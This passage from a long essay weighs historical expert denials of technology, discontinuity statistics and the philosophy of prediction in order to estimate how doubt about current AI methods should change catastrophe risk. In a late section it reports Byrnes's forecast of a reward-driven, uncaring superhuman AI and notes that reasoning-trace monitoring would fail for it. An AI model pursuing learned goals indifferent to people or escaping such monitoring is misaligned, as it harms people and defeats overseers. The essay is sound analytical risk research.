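Rutherford is one of many eminent people who dismissed a technology that later arrived, and lists of such remarks are popular. For example, Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* reports that Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible in 1895, and that a 1903 *New York Times* editorial predicted a working one would take between one and ten million years. Such lists leave out the denials that proved correct, but the individual cases are still worth examining because the experts were wrong in different ways.

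### Newcomb's demonstration

Simon Newcomb was probably the best-known American astronomer of his day. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, which *McClure's Magazine* published in September 1901, he argued that building a flying machine able to carry even one man would require discovering a new metal or a new force.

His main reason was that a machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. A machine the size of a watch might fly around a room, but larger versions would soon be too heavy to lift themselves. Newcomb thought birds supported this, since the largest he considered, the condor, weighs much less than a man. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry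 nothing heavier than an insect.

The square-cube law is correct. Wilbur and Orville Wright had seen its effect as boys, when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size needs to fly only about 41 percent faster. Newcomb knew that speed helped, but he worried in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) that the pilot would be moving at several hundred feet per second and would fall as soon as he slowed down to land. The Wrights' wings were big enough, and lifted well enough, to fly more slowly than that. Their longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, or about 44 feet per second through the air.

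Newcomb became notorious for writing, in the 1906 book, that "no possible combination" of existing materials, machines and sources of power could carry people long distances through the air, and that this seemed as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be. According to the preface, dated June 1906, the chapter came mainly from an article in *The Independent*. That article appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. Newcomb may well have written the sentence before the flight, but he still kept it in the book two and a half years later, when the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing. Few people had seen them do it, and many who heard about it didn't believe it. Newcomb had, if anything, become more doubtful. In the 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that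 let people fly between continents. In the book he called this only "not impossible".

Newcomb's mistake differs from Rutherford's because Rutherford was right about the one method he dismissed, while Newcomb wrongly dismissed every method then available. A machine of wood, cloth, wire and a small gasoline engine was enough for flight. Newcomb was a paradigm skeptic who left room for a breakthrough, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel, and who wrote that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention". His case is therefore a warning to people who are sure that current AI methods will fail. It is weaker support for Russell's claim that a missing idea can turn up at any time, since flight needed an invention but no fundamental discovery.

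In 1901, Newcomb complained that people who doubted flight was possible always heard about the philosophers who had declared things impossible that were later done. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a poor inference when applied to a wonder that people have long sought and never found. The logic is sound, and he had a good example in the expedition to Texas that Congress had recently funded to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called it absurd. The scientists were right, but lists of famous predictions leave them out. Newcomb's own denial of flight was already a stock example of a failed prediction by 1911, when *Scientific American* quoted it in "Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight", a report on a long-distance flight.

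### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In 1901 the Wrights were not much more hopeful than Newcomb. In a 1908 speech reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Not Within a Thousand Years*, from an online museum about the brothers, reports that he said on the train home from that summer's trials that man would not fly within a thousand years. The fifty-year figure comes from Wilbur himself, though he gave it seven years later to an audience that would have enjoyed the joke. He was flying 28 months after he left the camp, so even fifty years was about 21 times too long. Wilbur knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, and his error was still bigger than Fermi's about the reactor.

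Wilbur had good reason to be discouraged. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift the brothers had calculated, and when he tried to turn one way it sometimes swung the other. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall that Hiram Maxim abandoned his work after spending $100,000, that the gliding pioneers Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in experiments, and that the public had come to class flight with perpetual motion. Octave Chanute, an engineer and outside expert who visited the camp, judged the prospects better than Wilbur did. He told the brothers that their results were better than those of any of their predecessors.

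The obstacle was largely bad data, though Wilbur had thought it was a limit set by nature. Designers relied on published tables of air pressure, and recognized authorities differed by 50 percent on even the simplest measurement in them. Within months of Wilbur's forecast, he and Orville had corrected the figures. They built their own testing apparatus back in Dayton and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. With the new figures, they made almost 1,000 successful glides in the autumn of 1902.

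Wilbur told the 1908 audience that the experience had put him off prediction for good, but in a letter published as *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he maintained that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He also mocked three rival enthusiasts who had predicted, two years earlier, that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit in a French machine in January 1908, so Wilbur had probably been too pessimistic again, though his rivals had been much too optimistic.

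### Fusion, cold fusion and nanotechnology

Experts have also predicted breakthroughs that did not arrive on time. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion joins light nuclei, as happens in the sun. The forecast had some basis. Physicists understood the reaction, the United States had already set off a hydrogen bomb, and fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in under four years.

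In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion in a hot gas. John Cockcroft, who had split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, said he was 90 percent certain. Within months his team found that the neutrons they had detected came from another process. In December 2022 lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. More than seventy years after Bhabha spoke, no fusion plant sells electricity. This history counts against the expectation that engineering follows quickly once the principle is known.

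The experts who rejected cold fusion were right. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Physicists objected that ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen releases nearly a trillion neutrons per second for each watt of heat, so a cell producing a few watts would have killed the people standing next to it. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect reliably, and a panel convened by the US Department of Energy reported that November that the evidence was not convincing. A project funded by Google reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect either. Someone who had learned from Rutherford's example to distrust confident physicists would have been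 wrong about cold fusion.

Self-replicating nanotechnology is the closest of the three to the AI debate, because people feared it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. Russell mentioned this "gray goo" scenario alongside AI in 2014. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such assemblers could not work because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. By 2004 he was also arguing that molecular manufacturing would not require free-living replicators.

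Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built the self-copying machine it described, so Smalley's claim that such a machine is impossible has not been refuted. This doesn't prove him right. Bacteria already copy themselves, much as birds flew before people did, and in 1900 people who doubted human flight could have pointed to a much longer record of failure.

### A tally of denials

The cases above include denials that proved wrong, such as Newcomb's, and promises that remain unfulfilled, such as Bhabha's. Only the denials are relevant to testing the Rutherford–Szilard argument. Calculating how often such denials prove wrong requires a list of all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

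An invented example shows how much the missing denials matter. Suppose that experts have declared 100 technologies impossible or very remote, and that people remember ten of these declarations:

| What happened | Denials made | Denials remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody built it within ten years | 6 | 5 |
| Somebody built it later | 14 | 4 |
| Nobody has built it | 80 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

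Anyone relying on memory will think that nine in ten expert denials prove wrong, and half of them within a decade. The true figures are 20 percent and 6 percent. The same ten remembered cases could also come from a much longer list. If experts had made 1,000 denials instead of 100, and the same 20 had been refuted, only 2 percent would have failed. Collecting more anecdotes would not help, because collectors choose them by how they ended.

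The weight an expert's denial deserves depends on how often such denials prove wrong. At 90 percent, a denial would be a reason to expect the technology to arrive, which is how people sometimes use the story of Rutherford and Szilard. At 20 percent, it is decent evidence against arrival, although a 6 percent chance within ten years is still too high to ignore if the technology could be catastrophic. At 0.6 percent within ten years, the rate on the longer list, a denial would be reassuring for most purposes.

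Skeptics' examples are biased too, because people remember failed promises, such as fusion always being twenty years away, better than technologies that arrived when promised. The bottom row of the table is also provisional, since some of those 80 technologies may yet appear, and recent denials have had little time to be proved wrong.

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of real denials. Doing it well would be difficult, because someone would have to decide who counts as an expert and whether "not by present means" is a denial. The second decision would determine how Rutherford is scored. Experts also tend to deny only what somebody is proposing, so even a perfect tally would leave out inventions that nobody had thought of. Newcomb remarked that a clever person in 1800, asked to imagine the coming century, would have thought of flying machines but not of the railway or the telephone.

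### How AI Impacts measured jumps

Without a list of denials, researchers have instead counted sudden jumps in technical progress, which is easier. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, collected cases for *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. Its researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, offering the public a bounty for suggestions. They then found historical data on measures such as the length of the longest bridge or the energy in a kilogram of explosive. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

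They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. Where progress had been exponential, they compared growth in percentage terms instead. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

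They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events account for those 14, and Katja Grace describes them one by one in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020):

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egypt began to build in stone on a colossal scale |
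| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a giant ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new cable, after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away |
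| Nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Airplanes' range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of design, at a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets' range reached another continent |
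| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of ceramics |

Most of these events did not prove any expert wrong. Engineers could have built Brunel's ship and the Paris Gun earlier if anyone had wanted them. Grace thinks the missile was predictable, because a rocket has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, and rocket speeds were already rising faster than airplane speeds. The 1919 flight also depended on crossing a threshold. By her estimate, the Wrights' first machine was only about six years ahead of ocean liners in speed, but airplanes could not compete until they had the range to cross an ocean, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships.

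The discovery of warmer superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, most closely resembles the events of 1933 to 1939. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen only slightly. Physicists had a good theory, the standard one from 1957, and took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, or roughly −243 °C. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the following year another did so above 90 kelvins. Three of the ten events contradicted an expert's denial, if we generously count nuclear weapons as refuting Rutherford and the Atlantic flight as refuting Newcomb.

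Grace's round numbers give a rough estimate for nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts used fuller data in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* and got about 7,000 years.

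The bomb was not a leap in cost, however. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough and probably overstates the bomb's relative cost, since it sets a finished weapon against bulk explosive. These figures would have been little comfort to anyone in 1945, but they show that whether a technology jumped depends on what one measures.

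The jump of 1945 also did not surprise the people who produced it. AI Impacts notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, and suggests that the project may have received so much money because they foresaw the jump. The surprise was the discovery of fission, which is not a data point in any of the trends.

### What the counts add up to

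About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and trends averaged one such jump per thousand years. The researchers call these figures a loose upper bound, because they picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But they may have missed some jumps, because their data for early centuries is sparse and some trends cover short periods. The two AI trends they examined, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose about fourteen times faster than before. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is general, it would be unwise to assume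 slow progress after a breakthrough.

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, also from 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After some quick reading on each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. Among the technologies with a big jump, excluding printing, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1 percent chance per year.

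Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are more subjective, since one person with an interest in jumps made all the judgments. An AI Impacts researcher replied that, of the eight technologies both projects covered, Sempere had marked seven as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Another reader doubted that the exercise was useful, because almost anything looks gradual to someone who digs through enough archives afterwards. He thought it more useful to ask whom a change took by surprise. European ships, for example, grew gradually but still surprised the Aztecs.

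### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove, may be a better model for a missing idea than jumps in bridge length, because settling a conjecture takes an idea and it is usually clear when somebody has found it. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, describes how in 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and settled them, and updated the list in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for unfinished cases. A conjecture posed in 1950 and still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least 70 years, rather than being discarded or treated as permanent. A tally of expert denials would need to treat unresolved cases such as nanotechnology the same way.

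The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Here the rate is about 0.6 percent, which amounts to about 6 percent over a decade and 26 percent over fifty years. A conjecture that has been open for two centuries is therefore as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. If missing ideas in AI behaved like this, a long record of failure would make success next year neither more nor less likely.

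Bergal warns that people remember conjectures selectively. They may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody proved it, which would make the half-life look too short, but they also remember problems for being hard, which would make it look too long. A more serious problem is that AI can now do some of the research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026 AI models had solved over half the research-level problems in a test called First Proof. A half-life calculated from centuries of work by human mathematicians is therefore a poor guide to how long a conjecture posed today will stay open. Sempere allowed for this when he noted that his rates might hold only while humans did the research.

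### An invention nobody has described

These counts are evidence against both the view that technology always advances smoothly and the view that a revolution could come any day. They include ten clear exceptions to smooth progress, but large jumps turned up only about once per thousand years of a trend, or 0.1 percent a year. The rate depends heavily on what one counts. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a jump within twenty years is about 2 percent. At Sempere's 1 percent, it is about 18 percent, but that rate applies only to technologies that eventually jump, and nobody can know in advance that a given technology is one of them.

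An unknown invention has no trend to extrapolate, and it may not need a large jump in any measure. AI systems could improve gradually and still cross some threshold, as airplanes did before 1919. The averages also don't account for effort. The Wrights worked with the profits of a bicycle shop, while the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a rate averaged over such cases is weak evidence about a field with a budget far larger than either. Applying any of these figures to superhuman AI requires deciding whether it is more like an open conjecture or a bigger ship, and that depends on what one believes about AI.

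## How doubt about current methods should change a risk estimate

A base rate for inventions is useful only if inventions are predictable on average. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict a radically new idea. If that rules out every kind of estimate, neither Russell nor his critics can say how likely a breakthrough is.

### Predicting an idea nobody has had

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that scientific laws let us predict the course of history, as Marxists claimed to predict the collapse of capitalism. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences history and that nobody can rationally predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history. Knowledge is unpredictable in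 this sense because anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it today. Popper had developed his main criticisms by 1935, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, but he thought they showed only that historical prophecy was a poor method. By 1957 he believed he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described two people in the Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because stating the prediction means working out the concept. Blakely explains in *New Left Humanism,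 Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* that MacIntyre regarded unpredictability as a "central feature of human life" and used it against managers and officials who claimed that social science let them steer society.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that we cannot foresee science's future questions as well as its answers. In a passage quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, he wrote that Aristotle, however clever, could not have considered the problems of quantum electrodynamics. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* argues that future innovations in goods and services are also unpredictable, even in principle.

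Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, used this argument against Russell in the seventh chapter of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Russell holds that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, and Larson replies that if ingenuity is that unpredictable, dire forecasts about what it will produce have no basis either. His last chapter, *The End of Science?*, puts the burden of proof on those who expect human-level AI and says that current AI cannot grow into general intelligence "absent a fundamental discovery". He argues that general intelligence requires both induction, or generalizing from examples, and abduction, the leap to a plausible explanation of something puzzling. Current AI works by induction, and he holds that no amount of induction adds up to abduction.

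David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, reaches a similar position from Popper's philosophy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He counts any forecast that depends on future discoveries as prophecy, whether hopeful or gloomy. Deutsch thinks artificial general intelligence is possible because no law of physics forbids it. But he also thinks building it will take a breakthrough in philosophy, since nobody understands how people create new explanations.

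### The content of a discovery and its rate

Mises Wire objects that Popper made his conclusion true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then nobody has any of it now, but it does not follow that the future holds surprises. Similarly, a professor can tell a class that nobody can answer a question whose answer they do not know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically correct but of little help here, because everyone in the dispute about AI, including Mises Wire, accepts that there will be surprises. They disagree about what anyone can say about those surprises beforehand.

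People can often say what an invention will do before anyone knows how to make it. Mises Wire mentions that people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, and in 1933 Szilard knew what his fuel had to do, five years before anyone found it. Even MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted an easier way of moving heavy loads without describing the wheel. The term "superhuman AI" likewise describes what a machine can do and leaves open how it does it. People can therefore discuss such a machine even though, as the wheel argument shows, nobody can describe the missing idea behind it.

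People can estimate how often ideas of a certain kind turn up without being able to describe the ideas themselves. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. AI Impacts made the same kind of estimate for mathematical conjectures without knowing what any future proof would contain. MacIntyre's own views are compatible with such estimates. Blakely reports that he accepted generalizations about society that hold "generally and for the most part", and *After Virtue* even counts it as common knowledge that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. The futurist Anders Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, likewise held that Popper's critique goes too far in places and that some forms of long-range prediction survive it.

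Popper's argument against historical prediction does apply to superhuman AI. His preface limits the argument to outcomes that new knowledge may affect, and the arrival of superhuman AI is plainly one. A follower of his could also object that house fires are a bad comparison, because one fire does not change the chemistry of the next, whereas a discovery can change how people make all later ones, as AI is now doing in mathematics. This is a good objection to trusting any single rate. The historical rates already range from about 0.1 to 1 percent a year, and nothing guarantees that AI falls within that range. But being unsure whether the rate is very low or quite high does not show that it is very low.

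Larson's objection is therefore weaker than it looks. It works against anyone who claims to know that superhuman AI is coming, but not against someone who gives it a 30 percent chance. The Wire Science's *a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability of True AI* points out that he targeted inevitability from the opening pages, and he never denied that true AI was possible. The objection applies equally to reassurance. Rescher wrote, in words collected by Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher*, that "present-day science cannot speak for future science", and a promise that nobody will find the missing idea this century is also a claim about future science.

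Larson himself makes the kind of forecast that his objection would rule out. In his last chapter, he draws on an unpublished manuscript from the early 1950s by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics. Larson argues that large budgets and corporate control discourage original thinkers, that a few large companies now steer AI toward quick profits, and that these conditions will "militate against" the discovery of a theory of general intelligence. This is an argument that the hazard rate is low, and it may be a good one. Russell makes a similar complaint about the money going to a single strategy.

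*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more practical reason to estimate the risk anyway. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, must rely on rough and disputed probabilities because there are no others. Declining to give a number does not avoid this, since whatever a government or company does will make sense only if the risk is above or below some level.

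### Two routes to superhuman AI

Suppose that superhuman AI can arrive in two ways. Let C be the event that current methods produce it, and B the event that a new method produces it if current methods fail. The total risk of catastrophe over some period is then:

Risk = P(C) × R<sub>C</sub> + P(not C) × P(B) × R<sub>B</sub>

R<sub>C</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the conditional risks of current methods and of the new method. Paradigm skepticism means assigning a low value to P(C). This lowers the formula's first term but raises P(not C), so some of the probability taken from current methods goes to the new method.

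Suppose the period is 25 years and the conditional risk is 10 percent on both routes. These inputs, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative, not estimates. If the hazard rate for a new method is 2 percent a year, the chance that nobody finds one in 25 years is 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 60 percent, so P(B) is about 40 percent. Someone who gives current methods an even chance of success gets a risk of 5.0 percent from current methods and 2.0 percent from a new one, for a total of 7.0 percent. If a critique of neural networks then convinces this person to cut P(C) from 50 percent to 10 percent, current methods contribute 1.0 percent and a new method contributes 3.6 percent, for a total of 4.6 percent. Cutting P(C) by four-fifths therefore lowers the estimated risk by only about a third.

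With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, P(B) is only about 2.5 percent. The same change of mind then lowers the total by more than three-quarters, from about 5.1 percent to 1.2 percent.

| Hazard rate for a new method | P(B) over 25 years | Total risk if P(C) = 50% | Total risk if P(C) = 10% | Total risk if P(C) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.6% a year | 14% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
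| 1% a year | 22% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 2% a year | 40% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 5% a year | 72% | 8.6% | 7.5% | 7.2% |

The last column is for a person who is certain that current methods will fail. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year, that person's risk estimate is still 4.0 percent, and further criticism of neural networks can't reduce it. This is the sound core of Russell's position, and the table shows how much it depends on the hazard rate. At 0.1 percent a year, a skeptic is largely right to feel reassured.

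The calculation favors Russell in one respect, because it assumes that one new idea would be enough, while he thinks several are missing. If a new method needs two ideas, each with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, and nobody can look for the second until someone has found the first, the chance of getting both within 25 years is about 9 percent instead of 40. With three such ideas, it is just over 1 percent. If researchers could look for two ideas at the same time, the chance of finding both would be about 16 percent. Allowing time to build the machine matters much less. Fermi's team needed almost four years after the discovery of fission to start a reactor, and the same delay here cuts P(B) only from 40 percent to 35. A paradigm skeptic who believes that AI lacks several deep ideas therefore has a better reason for calm than one who believes it lacks only one, and Russell's own account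 of the field is closer to the first skeptic's view than his tone suggests.

The example also holds P(B) fixed while P(C) falls, but whether it should depends on why someone doubts current methods. Russell's complaint that circuits are less expressive than programs concerns one way of building AI and does not affect the prospects of others. Larson claims that nobody has "the slightest clue" how to build general intelligence by any method, and anyone who accepts this should lower P(B) as well. If a critique lowers P(C) to 10 percent and also lowers the hazard rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent a year, the total falls from 7.0 percent to about 2.1 percent instead of 4.6.

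A failure of current methods would change the hazard rate in other ways. If investors lost their money, many researchers would lose their jobs, though some of those who remained would be free to try something else. Even if current methods fell short of superhuman AI, they might still speed up the search for a replacement. Models that solve research-level mathematics problems are already useful to people looking for new algorithms. They also make it harder to believe Larson's claim that systems trained on data cannot come up with explanations of their own.

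### Safer or more dangerous than what it replaces

There is no reason to expect a new method to be exactly as dangerous as the old one. In the formula, each percentage point that a skeptic takes off P(C) removes R<sub>C</sub> hundredths of a point of risk through current methods and adds P(B) × R<sub>B</sub> hundredths through the new one. Skepticism therefore lowers the estimate only if R<sub>C</sub> is greater than P(B) × R<sub>B</sub>. With the hazard rate at 2 percent a year and R<sub>C</sub> still at 10 percent, the results are:

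| Conditional risk of the new method | Total risk if P(C) = 50% | Total risk if P(C) = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 14.9% | 18.8% |

At about 25 percent, doubts about current methods make no difference to the total, and above that they increase it. If breakthroughs are rare enough, these doubts always lower it. At 0.1 percent a year, the new method would have to be some forty times as dangerous as current ones to prevent this, which is impossible if current ones already carry a 10 percent risk.

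Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, is the clearest example of the bottom row. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he doubts that language models will ever become superhuman. He expects superhuman AI to come from a method not yet invented that resembles how the human brain learns. Brains show that such a method is possible. Byrnes suspects that its core is fairly simple and that it would run on much less hardware than language models need. If so, a small group could go quickly from an unimpressive prototype to a superhuman machine while everyone else was watching the big data centers.

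Byrnes also thinks this machine would be worse than a language model. Language models get most of their behavior from imitating what people write, so they pick up ordinary human habits along with human skills. A brain-like machine would learn by reinforcement and plan toward whatever its rewards had taught it to want. People have rewards too, but in his view they also have inborn social drives that make most of them care about one another, and nobody knows how to build those drives into a machine. Without them, he expects something like a ruthless sociopath, which would understand people's feelings but be indifferent to them. Much existing safety work would not help. For example, researchers now monitor language models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out, and they could not do this with a machine that did not think in words.

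Byrnes's guess that the missing method is simple is the weakest part of his argument, because the existence of brains shows only that the method is possible. Current methods also differ less from the one he expects than they used to, because companies now train their models by reinforcement as well as on human text. If he is right about what reinforcement does, current methods may already carry some of the danger he expects from a new one. That would raise R<sub>C</sub> and make doubts about current methods more reassuring.

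Deutsch agrees with Byrnes that today's AI lacks a fundamental idea, but he expects the idea to yield something much less frightening. In his view, anything that can create new explanations is a person. It could criticize its own goals, as people can, and its moral understanding would improve by the same process as its science. He thinks people should raise such a being as a member of their society, and that enslaving it would be a good way to make it an enemy. *AGI isn't close*, an essay by an admirer of Deutsch and Popper, concludes that the fear of artificial general intelligence is "unnecessary" and that the usual pessimistic forecasts are prophecy. The essay was an entry in the Future Fund Worldview Prize, a contest offering money for arguments that would change a charitable fund's views on the future of AI.

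The central disagreement between Byrnes and Deutsch is whether a mind that understands morality will come to care about it. History gives Deutsch some support, since people have abandoned slavery and other cruelties partly through argument. But everyone in those arguments started with roughly the same social drives, so history cannot show what argument would do to a mind without them. The few people who seem to lack these drives give some reason to doubt that argument would make a mind like that care. And if nobody can foresee the idea that will make artificial general intelligence possible, Deutsch's followers cannot be sure of his forecast that the result will be a reasonable colleague.

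Russell's view lies between them. He blames the fixed objective and thinks a different design could be safe, so for him R<sub>B</sub> depends on how researchers use the time before the breakthrough. Time spent on techniques that work only for language models would be worth much less than time spent on changing the design.

### If the reassuring argument is itself mistaken

So far P(C) has been whatever the skeptic thinks it is. But the skeptic got it from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to reports that put the risk of a disaster very low. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the report's argument is sound, then:

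P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two gives one in a million, so the probability of disaster is about a thousand times what the report stated. The chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were watched as closely as the leading ones.

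Their main examples are particle colliders. Critics feared that one at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might produce strangelets, one of the hypothetical dangers that Russell mentioned in 2014. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. The analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It treated the survival of the earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected the flaw. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the risk is higher than stated.

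*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which is far smaller than the chance that any human argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was between 20 and 40 million years old was an error of theory, because he did not know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. Checking his calculation would not have helped. An argument about the limits of neural networks could contain the same kind of error, because it relies on assumptions about what intelligence requires, and there is no settled theory of that.

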